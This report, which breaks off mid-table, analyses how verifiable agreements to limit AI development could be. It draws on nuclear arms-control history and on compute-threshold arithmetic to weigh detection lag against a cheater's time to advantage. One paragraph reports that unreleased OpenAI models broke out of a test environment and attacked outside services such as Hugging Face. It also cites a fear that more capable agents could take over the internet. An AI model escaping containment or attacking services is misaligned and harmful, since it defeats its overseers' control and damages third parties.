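# Detection delay and the payoff of cheating on AI agreements: when is verification good enough?

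## Secret violations of AI agreements and why the delay before discovery matters

An agreement to limit AI development is a promise between companies, or between governments, to keep some part of their AI work below a set size or speed. As of early December 2026, the leading developers have no such agreement, but the heads of several of them are now asking for one, and the governments of the United States and China have begun to discuss the risks that would motivate it. As with arms control agreements, a party could sign and then secretly continue the work it promised to limit. The other parties would probably find out eventually, but much depends on how long that takes.

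In a hypothetical case, two AI companies, Alder and Birch, agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On 1 January Birch starts a secret run ten times that size, on 100,000 chips that Alder does not know about. At the start of August a former Birch engineer gives Alder documents that make the violation nearly certain. Alder's managers spend some weeks checking them and arguing about what to do, then go to the government, which orders Birch to switch the chips off. Birch does so at the start of November. The run ended in mid-October, so Birch has had the finished model for about two weeks. It would have needed until the end of December to turn that model into a research lead that Alder could not close.

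### The timeline and its symbols

Four intervals describe what happened, and they recur in every later calculation.

| Symbol | What it measures | Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| D, detection lag | From the start of the violation until another party has evidence it is willing to act on | 7 months |
| L, response delay | From that finding until a countermeasure takes effect | 3 months |
| A, time to advantage | From the start of the violation until it yields an advantage that a response can no longer undo | 12 months |
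| w, response window | A minus L: the longest detection lag that still leaves time for an effective response | 9 months |

The detection lag, D, ends only when the other party is willing to act on what it has learned. If Alder had heard rumours in April and dismissed them, D would still be seven months, because a rumour that nobody will act on does not stop the violation. L covers everything after that point: confirming the evidence, deciding what to do, persuading whoever has the power to intervene, and waiting for the intervention to take effect. A does not necessarily end when the training run does. Birch had its model in October, but having a trained model did not yet give it a lead.

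Alder acted in time. Discovery took seven months and the decision took three, which left two months before the twelve-month deadline. If the engineer had come forward at the start of November instead of August, the chips would have shut down at the start of February, a month too late. The result would have been the same if the engineer had come forward in August but Alder had taken six months to decide. Deciding a month faster is therefore worth as much as detecting the violation a month sooner, though proposals for verifying AI agreements tend to focus on detection.

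Alder cannot know any of this when it signs. Whether and when an engineer comes forward is partly luck, so Alder can only estimate the probability of different values of D. The timely-detection test, which descends from the standard that American officials applied to arms treaties, therefore requires D plus L to be shorter than A with a stated probability. If Alder estimates an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret run within nine months, the agreement passes if the required probability is 80 per cent but fails if it is 95 per cent.

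On the morning of 1 January, Birch has to decide whether the secret run is worth starting. The deterrence test requires that a secret violation have a lower expected payoff than compliance, where the expected payoff is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agreement can pass one test and fail the other. If Alder would almost certainly catch Birch in time, but the only consequence would be an order to stop, Birch has little to lose by trying. If Alder had only a 50% chance of catching Birch in time, but the government would break up Birch if it were caught, Birch may well leave the chips idle, even though Alder couldn't count on stopping Birch if it were reckless enough to go ahead.

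### Training runs and compute limits

Developers make a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude by passing text and other data through a network of billions of numbers and adjusting those numbers to improve the outputs. A sustained period of this is called a training run. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work, and for how long. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, Birch's 100,000 chips, if they are H100s, perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total and reach 10^27 after about 290 days.

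The same chips reach the agreed limit of 10^26 after 29 days, so Birch doesn't break the agreement until the end of January, and an inspector who visited before then would find a legal training run. The timeline above starts on 1 January because Birch begins to gain from that day. To catch Birch earlier, an agreement would have to require the parties to declare large clusters of chips, so that hiding one was itself a breach.

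Proposals for limits usually focus on compute, the computing capacity used to develop or run AI, because it is the most physical part of AI. Outsiders can count chips, very few companies can make the advanced ones, and 100,000 of them draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity and give off as much heat. More compute has also, on the whole, produced more capable models. A limit on capability itself would be closer to what people worry about, but testing it requires access to the model, and a party that is cheating will not hand over a model it denies having. Better algorithms are also hard to monitor, because a single researcher can know one without writing it down.

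Compute is still a rough proxy. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, and much of their computing goes into experiments rather than one giant training run. Partly for this reason, the proposals of 2026 focus less on the size of a run than on automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests identifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Past a threshold, government would encourage companies to move staff and chips into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

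A violation of such a pause would be harder to detect than Birch's hidden cluster. A company could break the pause without extra chips or a secret building, by having some of its staff secretly use a model already on its servers. With a detection lag of seven months, which was good enough for Alder, the violation would be discovered several months after the pause had ended.

### Who the parties are, and why they might cheat

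The parties could be companies or states. Companies train the models, but they have no right to inspect each other, and competition regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less. States have intelligence agencies and can compel their own companies, but no court can enforce a bargain between them. An agreement between states also depends on each government knowing what its own developers are doing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both Washington and Beijing, the people who can evaluate an advanced model and the people with authority are mostly separate groups. If that is right, it affects L as well as D, since a government in which no agency is responsible for the problem will take longer to decide how to respond to a violation.

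Alder and Birch each have a reason to sign an agreement and a reason to cheat on it, because they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. Similarly, Alder and Birch would each most like to train without limit while the other holds back. Their second choice is that both hold back, since then neither has to skimp on safety work to keep up. Both racing comes third, and holding back alone comes last. Birch therefore does better by racing whether Alder races or holds back, and the same is true for Alder. So both race, even though both would prefer the outcome where both hold back.

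A promise alone changes none of this, but detection does, because it limits Birch's preferred outcome, racing alone, to D plus L months. After that, Alder races too or a government steps in, and Birch has traded a lasting truce for a ten-month head start. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much Birch can gain in ten months.

People in the industry describe their own position in similar terms. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by industry employees and published in July, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but are held back by competition at home and abroad, the prospect of record-breaking stock-market listings, and a president who does not want to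 lose the American edge over China. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Not everyone may rank the outcomes this way, however. In July, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than that one, could take over the whole internet. An executive who believed this might prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone and undetected, because the winner would end up with a system it could not control. Such an executive would cheat only out of fear that the other side already had. Quick detection helps here too, because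 it reassures each side that the other is complying. But Alder cannot know whether Birch's leaders think this way, and those leaders can change, so the designers of the verification system should assume that a party is tempted to cheat.

### The state of play in December 2026

In the July letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the option to control the pace, but did not propose a limit or call for slowing down now.

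How urgent the option is depends partly on how fast AI is speeding up its own development, and the evidence IFP gathered on this is mixed. Anthropic's measurements put its recent models on a new and steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI, as of August, saw no recent acceleration in its own benchmarks. Amodei later wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. If he is right, A is shrinking, and a detection lag that would have been tolerable in 2025 may now be too long.

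On 12 September industry leaders moved closer to the letter's position. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay in some form within nine hours of its appearance, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know the whole thing was a bid for favourable regulation. The dare is a fair test of sincerity, but a refusal would not prove the companies insincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma a sincere party would also decline to go first.

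Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones. He calls the first step, which in this report's terms is an attempt to shorten D, the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared in November. He concedes that some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult without government support.

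The White House has so far offered something lighter. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

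The current talks between the two governments date from the summit that Trump and Xi Jinping held in Beijing in May. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the meeting, but the Asia Society notes that Washington at first issued no parallel statement. The talks had little earlier work to build on. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides formally established the dialogue, agreed to hold the next exchange by November, and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements with the voluntary confidence-building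 measures of the Cold War rather than with arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule covers military use, so a country could follow it fully while training models of any size. The leaders disagreed about limits on development, with Xi urging coordination on safety and Trump opposing global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. IFP would like the United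 States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China now, before either side has agreed to anything that needs verifying.

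## The arms-control test: detecting a significant violation in time to respond

Before Washington and Beijing can prepare verification measures, they need some idea of how good those measures have to be. American officials began working this out for nuclear weapons in the late 1960s, once satellites could count Soviet missile silos. In July 1969 President Nixon wrote to Gerard Smith, his negotiator for the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), that he would accept limits on American forces only once he was sure of detecting a Soviet failure to observe theirs "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He did not expect to be 100 per cent sure, but the margin of uncertainty had to be one he judged reasonable.

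### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

The talks produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement stopped both sides from starting new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Neither agreement allowed on-site inspection, so each side relied on satellites, radars and listening posts, which the agreements call national technical means. This affected what the agreements could cover. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points out that the negotiators counted launchers rather than warheads because nobody could count warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused.

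Nixon told Congress in *SALT Issues for the Future* that "adequate verification" of any agreement was essential to both sides, and the term remained in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States in the 1970s considered a treaty adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk they created. Officials graded their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which cited Defense Secretary Harold Brown's July 1979 testimony on the second SALT treaty.

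Brown had applied the standard that April, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran. The New York Times reported him as saying that it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify the treaty adequately, but that the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete a programme that might violate it. He could accept a year of weaker monitoring because A, the time to advantage, was several times longer.

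Ronald Reagan's officials thought this standard too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union broke treaty provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow appeared to cheat at will. So they asked for "effective" verification, which meant detecting and responding to lesser violations as well. They also gave more weight to on-site inspection, which became part of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. That treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

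Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT and then advised Reagan, gave the best-known definition of effective verification when he explained to the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty what its supporters were promising. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes him as saying that if the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny it the benefit. The timely-detection test quantifies this definition.

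Nitze's definition does not cover the lesser violations that were supposed to distinguish the new standard from the old one. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were urging the Senate to approve a treaty. In the 1992 hearings on START, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

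### Monitoring, judging significance and responding

The case of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows that verification makes a treaty partner safer only if many people do their part. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, because one deep inside could help guide interceptors towards incoming missiles. This radar was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward. By Dewey's account, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months. Analysts concentrated on places such as known test sites, where they would have seen similar construction at once, and did not know to look near Krasnoyarsk.

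Finding the radar was a matter of monitoring, the data collection that intelligence agencies do. Somebody then had to decide how much the radar mattered, a question that a better satellite could not have settled. Dewey considered it militarily significant and among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who examined arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agreed that it was a clear-cut violation but thought it militarily insignificant because it would not have helped much in shooting down American missiles.

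The United States took its complaints to the two countries' joint commission for such disputes, with minimal results as of 1987, according to Dewey. The Soviets did eventually give up the radar. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft 2014) calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The strategist Fred Iklé had asked as early as 1961 what would follow detection. Officials who called a treaty verifiable were not promising that the United States would act on a violation, and many analysts of the 1970s and 1980s expected it to lack either the forces or the will to do so.

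The detection lag also depends on how much evidence a government demands before it acts. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Milburn and Watman (1979) argued that the United States should not wait for proof that would convince a court. It could question the Soviets on suspicion alone and treat an evasive answer as further evidence. This would shorten D, but a government that acts on weaker evidence will also accuse the innocent more often.

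The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the size of underground nuclear tests. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the shock waves that reached their seismographs. In 1987 the responsible agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded the cap, and Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. But the rock under the Soviet test site carries shock waves differently from the rock under Nevada, and the American correction for this was much too small. American scientists took measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. If the United States had responded with its own tests above the cap, it would have broken a treaty that the Soviets were probably keeping.

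### Why small violations could go unseen

Milburn and Watman thought that verification had no value apart from the treaty it protected. No court could enforce SALT, so the United States would gain nothing by proving a technical breach. They were concerned with whether the Soviets could secretly deploy enough weapons to change the strategic balance. They defined adequate verification as the level that makes timely discovery likely enough "to deter a significant violation". This definition combines the timely-detection test with the deterrence test, but Alder and Birch found that the two can lead to different conclusions.

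Cold War arsenals were so large that only a very big violation would have been significant. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so a hundred hidden ones would have added less than 2 per cent. *Verifying START*, in *Arms Control Today*, argued that only large-scale cheating would matter, since both sides would keep huge retaliatory forces, and that it would be easy to detect. Even a few hundred illegal warheads on mobile missiles would need secret bases, maintenance crews and command posts. The United States was therefore most likely to miss small violations, which mattered least.

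The tolerance shrinks as the limits fall. Under a limit of 1,000 warheads, the same hundred hidden warheads would add 10 per cent. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* likewise argued against the treaty that replaced START on the grounds that inspections designed for a limit of 6,000 would be inadequate for the much smaller arsenals that Barack Obama hoped to reach.

Milburn and Watman also tried to estimate the chance of hiding a new weapon. A weapon must be researched, developed, tested, produced and deployed, and American intelligence had at least a fair chance of detecting each stage except research. If the chance of detection was only one in two at each of the other four stages, the chance of hiding all four was (1/2)^4, or about 6 per cent. A major programme took around ten years, so a warning would probably come early enough to act on.

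The 6 per cent is too optimistic, though, because the multiplication is valid only if hiding one stage does not make the next easier to hide. A country that has found an unwatched site can develop, test and produce there, and its chance of escaping notice may be closer to 50 per cent than to 6. The Krasnoyarsk radar, though not a missile, went unnoticed for a year and a half for roughly this reason. Milburn and Watman's ten years are more reassuring than their 6 per cent, because they leave time to find a programme even after several failures to detect it.

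### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the most exact version of this standard. Its inspectors check whether countries that have renounced nuclear weapons are diverting material from power stations and laboratories to make bombs. The agency has therefore had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly its inspectors should notice it.

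The IAEA judges whether a violation is significant using the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. To set the deadline for detection, the agency estimates the conversion time, which is the time a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors' traditional detection goals are based on these estimates.

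| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or unused fuel | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

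Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The agency worries most about plutonium and highly enriched uranium because, as the table shows, a country that diverts them has little work left to make a weapon.

The conversion times assume a very well-prepared cheating country that has already built its factories, practised with dummy parts and finished every non-nuclear component. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. Most countries would take much longer, so these estimates are closer to the shortest plausible A than to a typical one.

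Even so, the deadlines leave little time for a response. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. If D equals A, then D plus L is longer than A whenever the response takes any time at all. For metal, the detection goal of one month is longer than the conversion time. A country as ready as the agency assumes could therefore have its bomb parts before the inspectors arrived. Inspection may still deter such a country, because it would expect to be found out, but it can't be relied on to stop it.

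The agency's goals cover protracted diversion as well as abrupt diversion. An abrupt diversion takes a significant quantity at once, while a protracted one removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. Inspectors look for abrupt diversions with periodic checks during the year and for protracted ones by balancing the material accounts at the end. When the agency evaluated its own performance, it gave more weight in practice to accounting for the quantities than to meeting the deadlines, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). More recently, it has set separate targets for each country. A target can specify the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, and the timely-detection test sets its requirement the same way.

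### Iran's one-year breakout time

Negotiators can also try to lengthen A, since detection can't always be quick enough. They did this in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. In arms control, a breakout is a violation that reaches its goal before the other side can respond. Iran's breakout time was how long it would need, if it abandoned the deal's limits, to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put this time at two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

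A simplified version of the calculation starts from the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making 28 kilograms from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. At about 0.9 units each per year, they could do about 4,600 units a year and would need about 14 months. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. Starting from that stock would save up to about 900 units and shorten the time to about a year.

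Halving the number of centrifuges would roughly double the breakout time, even if inspections did not improve. The deal also gave inspectors frequent access to the enrichment plant, so they would probably have noticed a breakout there within weeks. That left most of the year for L. The one-year figure excludes the time needed to build a weapon from the uranium, which would have given the other powers longer. But it assumes Iran would use the plant that inspectors were watching, and a secret plant could have made the real warning much shorter. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits.

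### The objection that small violations add up

Some critics rejected this approach, arguing that a country should not sign a treaty if the other side could get away with breaking it. The Carter administration gave them an opportunity to object in February 1978, when it conceded that some cheating on a second SALT agreement might go undetected. It said, however, that it would discover any violation in time to respond if the violation was large enough to alter the nuclear balance. That June, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that a series of small violations could together alter the balance.

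Its best example wasn't strictly a violation. The interim agreement of 1972 let both sides enlarge their missile silos by 10 to 15 per cent, but it was unclear whether this applied to one dimension or to all of them. A silo that is 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider has 52 per cent more volume. The Soviets stayed within the limit on silo dimensions, but they replaced a missile of 69 cubic metres with one of about 100. The United States had announced that it would regard such a missile as "heavy", and so subject to stricter limits, but the Soviets had never agreed to that definition. American intelligence detected the new missile, so clearer drafting would have helped more than better monitoring.

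Dewey worried about compounding uncertainties. Suppose the West believed that Moscow had 440 launchers for its SS-20 missiles when it really had 800. A treaty to halve the force would leave Moscow with 400 launchers instead of the expected 220. If the Soviets destroyed only the 220 that the West expected, they would have 580. Analysts were also unsure how many warheads some Soviet missiles carried, so an error in counting launchers could multiply an error in counting warheads. Dewey noted that a complete ban would help because verification is easier when the permitted number is zero. The INF Treaty, signed that December, was such a ban.

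The INF Treaty did not prevent all violations. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating some SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. American officials had not known they were there. The Soviets had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect, and American officials concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith. By then the Soviets had eliminated 1,846 other missiles under the treaty. Someone who believed that any undetected cheating was unacceptable would have had reason enough to reject the treaty because of the 72 missiles, but rejecting it would have left nearly 2,000 Soviet missiles in place.

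Both papers give good reasons to count small violations together, as Baker's wording and the IAEA's rules on protracted diversion do. A standard that allows no undetected cheating is much harder to defend, because no treaty can meet it. Without an agreement, each side also loses the information it would have provided. For example, the United States could learn from New START's database how many warheads Russia had declared on each deployed missile. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the treaty has now expired with nothing to replace it.

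### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

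A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered. Suppose that seismographs left 50 tremors a year unexplained and that inspectors chose among them at random. If a country hid one test, inspectors would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the site with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If the country needed ten tests to develop a useful weapon, the chance of inspectors visiting at least one test site would rise to about 50 per cent with three inspections and 81 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better, since they would choose the most suspicious tremors. But seismology could not determine how many secret tests would matter, or whether a 50 per cent risk was high enough.

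Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, concludes that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. *The Politics of Verification* (1999), by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, argues more broadly that people disagree about how much verification is enough largely because they disagree about the value of cooperating with the other side, a disagreement that better instruments cannot settle.

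Later treaties support her view. In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that American agencies would have less than high confidence in monitoring several of START's limits, including the number of warheads on some missiles. The administration still considered the treaty effectively verifiable, largely because it did not think Russia was able or inclined to cheat. Ten years later George W. Bush's administration signed a treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it. Washington was much less afraid of Moscow than it had been in the 1980s, though its monitoring instruments were no worse.

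The measurements still matter. Scientists settled the argument over the size of Soviet tests once they could measure at the site. But Reagan had to decide before he had those measurements, and a government that suspects a secret training run will often have to do the same.

### Daley's compute threshold

Daley applies these lessons to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Any training run above a certain amount of compute would be illegal unless the country declared it in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The parties would decide beforehand which breaches count as significant and what the consequences would be.

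Under this rule, Birch would have been in breach from the day it started its undeclared run. But the breach might be hard to prove that early, because a run that will cross the threshold in a month looks much like one that will stop short of it.

Daley's agreement would give each side warning of the other's large runs but would not limit them. He thinks both sides might want this if they expect any lead to be temporary, since neither would then have to prepare in a panic for a surprise. A side that expected a large lead to last would have strong reason to stay out and keep its work secret. Daley recognises that the comparison with nuclear treaties is weakest here. Some of those treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, and a race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might offer nothing similar.

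In his account, a threshold leaves four questions open: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a violation soon enough to be useful. He expects the answers to conflict. Access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets, a problem he takes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. Restricting access leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI tools would not necessarily help, because an inspector who can detect more from the same records can also infer more that the inspector has no right to know.

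China might also object to the bargain for a reason that dates from the early nuclear talks. The Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and Daley's agreement offers monitoring without any limit on development. If the two governments did accept it, they would still need an AI equivalent of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and an estimate of how soon a hidden training run could reach it.

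## How large a violation matters and how long it takes to carry out

The IAEA could settle on a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 because the harm to prevent was obviously a bomb, and physicists can calculate how much material a bomb needs. A secret training run produces a better model, but how much that matters depends on what its owner can do with it before the other side responds. Negotiators therefore have to decide which advantage they want to deny a cheater before anyone can estimate how many chips or months the cheater would need to gain it.

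### What counts as an advantage

If both sides have stopped improving their models, the lowest bar for a violation to matter is that it gives the violator a better model than the one its rival stopped at. A higher bar is a lead of a given number of months, long enough to exploit. The highest is reaching a decisive capability first, meaning a system so powerful that whoever has it can decide the outcome of the contest.

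These definitions can lead to very different conclusions about the same violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to a 36-month pause once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would have needed another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That level of AI can represent the decisive capability here.

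Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does not detect it for three years. With Gan's numbers, the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. When the leader restarts on schedule in month 36, it retakes the lead within two months and builds the decisive system first, in month 39.6.

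| Advantage that matters | Time to advantage (A) for the same secret programme |
|---|---|
| Passing the leader's frozen frontier | 12 months |
| A six-month lead | About 28 months |
| A nine-month lead | About 34 months |
| A twelve-month lead | Not reached before the leader restarts |
| Reaching the decisive capability first | Never |

Gan does not give the figures for a lead in months, but they follow from the same equations. A six-month lead here means as much progress as the leader would have made in its first six months at full speed. Counting the months since the violator passed its rival would be misleading, because if the rival has paused, that count rises every month even if the violator barely progresses.

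If the leader needs three months to respond, a two-year detection lag would be far too long under the lowest bar. It would be just short enough if only a six-month lead mattered. Under the highest bar, the leader would not need to detect the programme at all.

The right definition depends on what AI can do for its owner along the way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper calling for tighter controls on China's access to chips, argues that a government could field a new capability in hacking or autonomous targeting within weeks, which is a reason to worry about even a brief lead. If a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview before an American one, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but the example is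 still a good one.

The same paper says that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be an enormous advantage, and that the competition has no finish line. That fits a definition in months better than one based on arriving first. Someone who expects automated research to make progress explosively fast would disagree, since on that view a lead of a few weeks at the right moment could matter more than a year's lead earlier.

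The lowest bar is useless between near equals. If Alder and Birch have equally good models when they pause, any secret progress puts Birch ahead at once. A is then zero, and Gan points out that no finite amount of monitoring would deter a violation in that case. A leader that cheats poses a similar problem, because it is already ahead. An agreement between companies, or one that also has to restrain the leading country, therefore needs a definition in months. Choosing the number will be partly political, as it was when Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven.

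### From an advantage to a number of chips

Inspectors cannot see a nine-month lead in a data centre, so most proposals limit the size of training runs instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose such a limit reluctantly. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow development only with an approved argument that it was safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too immature for that. They also warn that a later agreement may have to cover training after the main run and the running of finished models.

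A limit on training compute can at least be converted into time:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The peak speed of an H100 is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, rounded to 10^15 in the Alder and Birch example. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 of these chips takes 10^26 / (10^4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 292 days.

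| H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 585 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 1,500,000 | 2 days | 19 days |

A violator can choose to use fewer chips, since a small cluster is easier to hide. This lengthens the detection lag, but it also lengthens A. The largest number in the table is the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The owner of such a site could violate an agreement without a secret building. If the whole site could work on one run at normal utilisation, a weekend of undeclared use would be enough for 10^26 operations.

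Scher and Thiergart worry that an agreement might exempt small data centres to save effort, and that a government could then link many sites of around 5,000 chips to train one model. Twenty such sites would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days if the connections between them caused no slowdown, or in 58 days if slow connections halved the chips' utilisation. This resembles the protracted diversion of nuclear material, and the remedy is also to count the small amounts together.

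### The size and length of current runs

By the standards of the leading companies, 10^26 operations is no longer a very large run. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Estimates for individual models are rougher, because companies seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI puts three models from 2025 at very different sizes:

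| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
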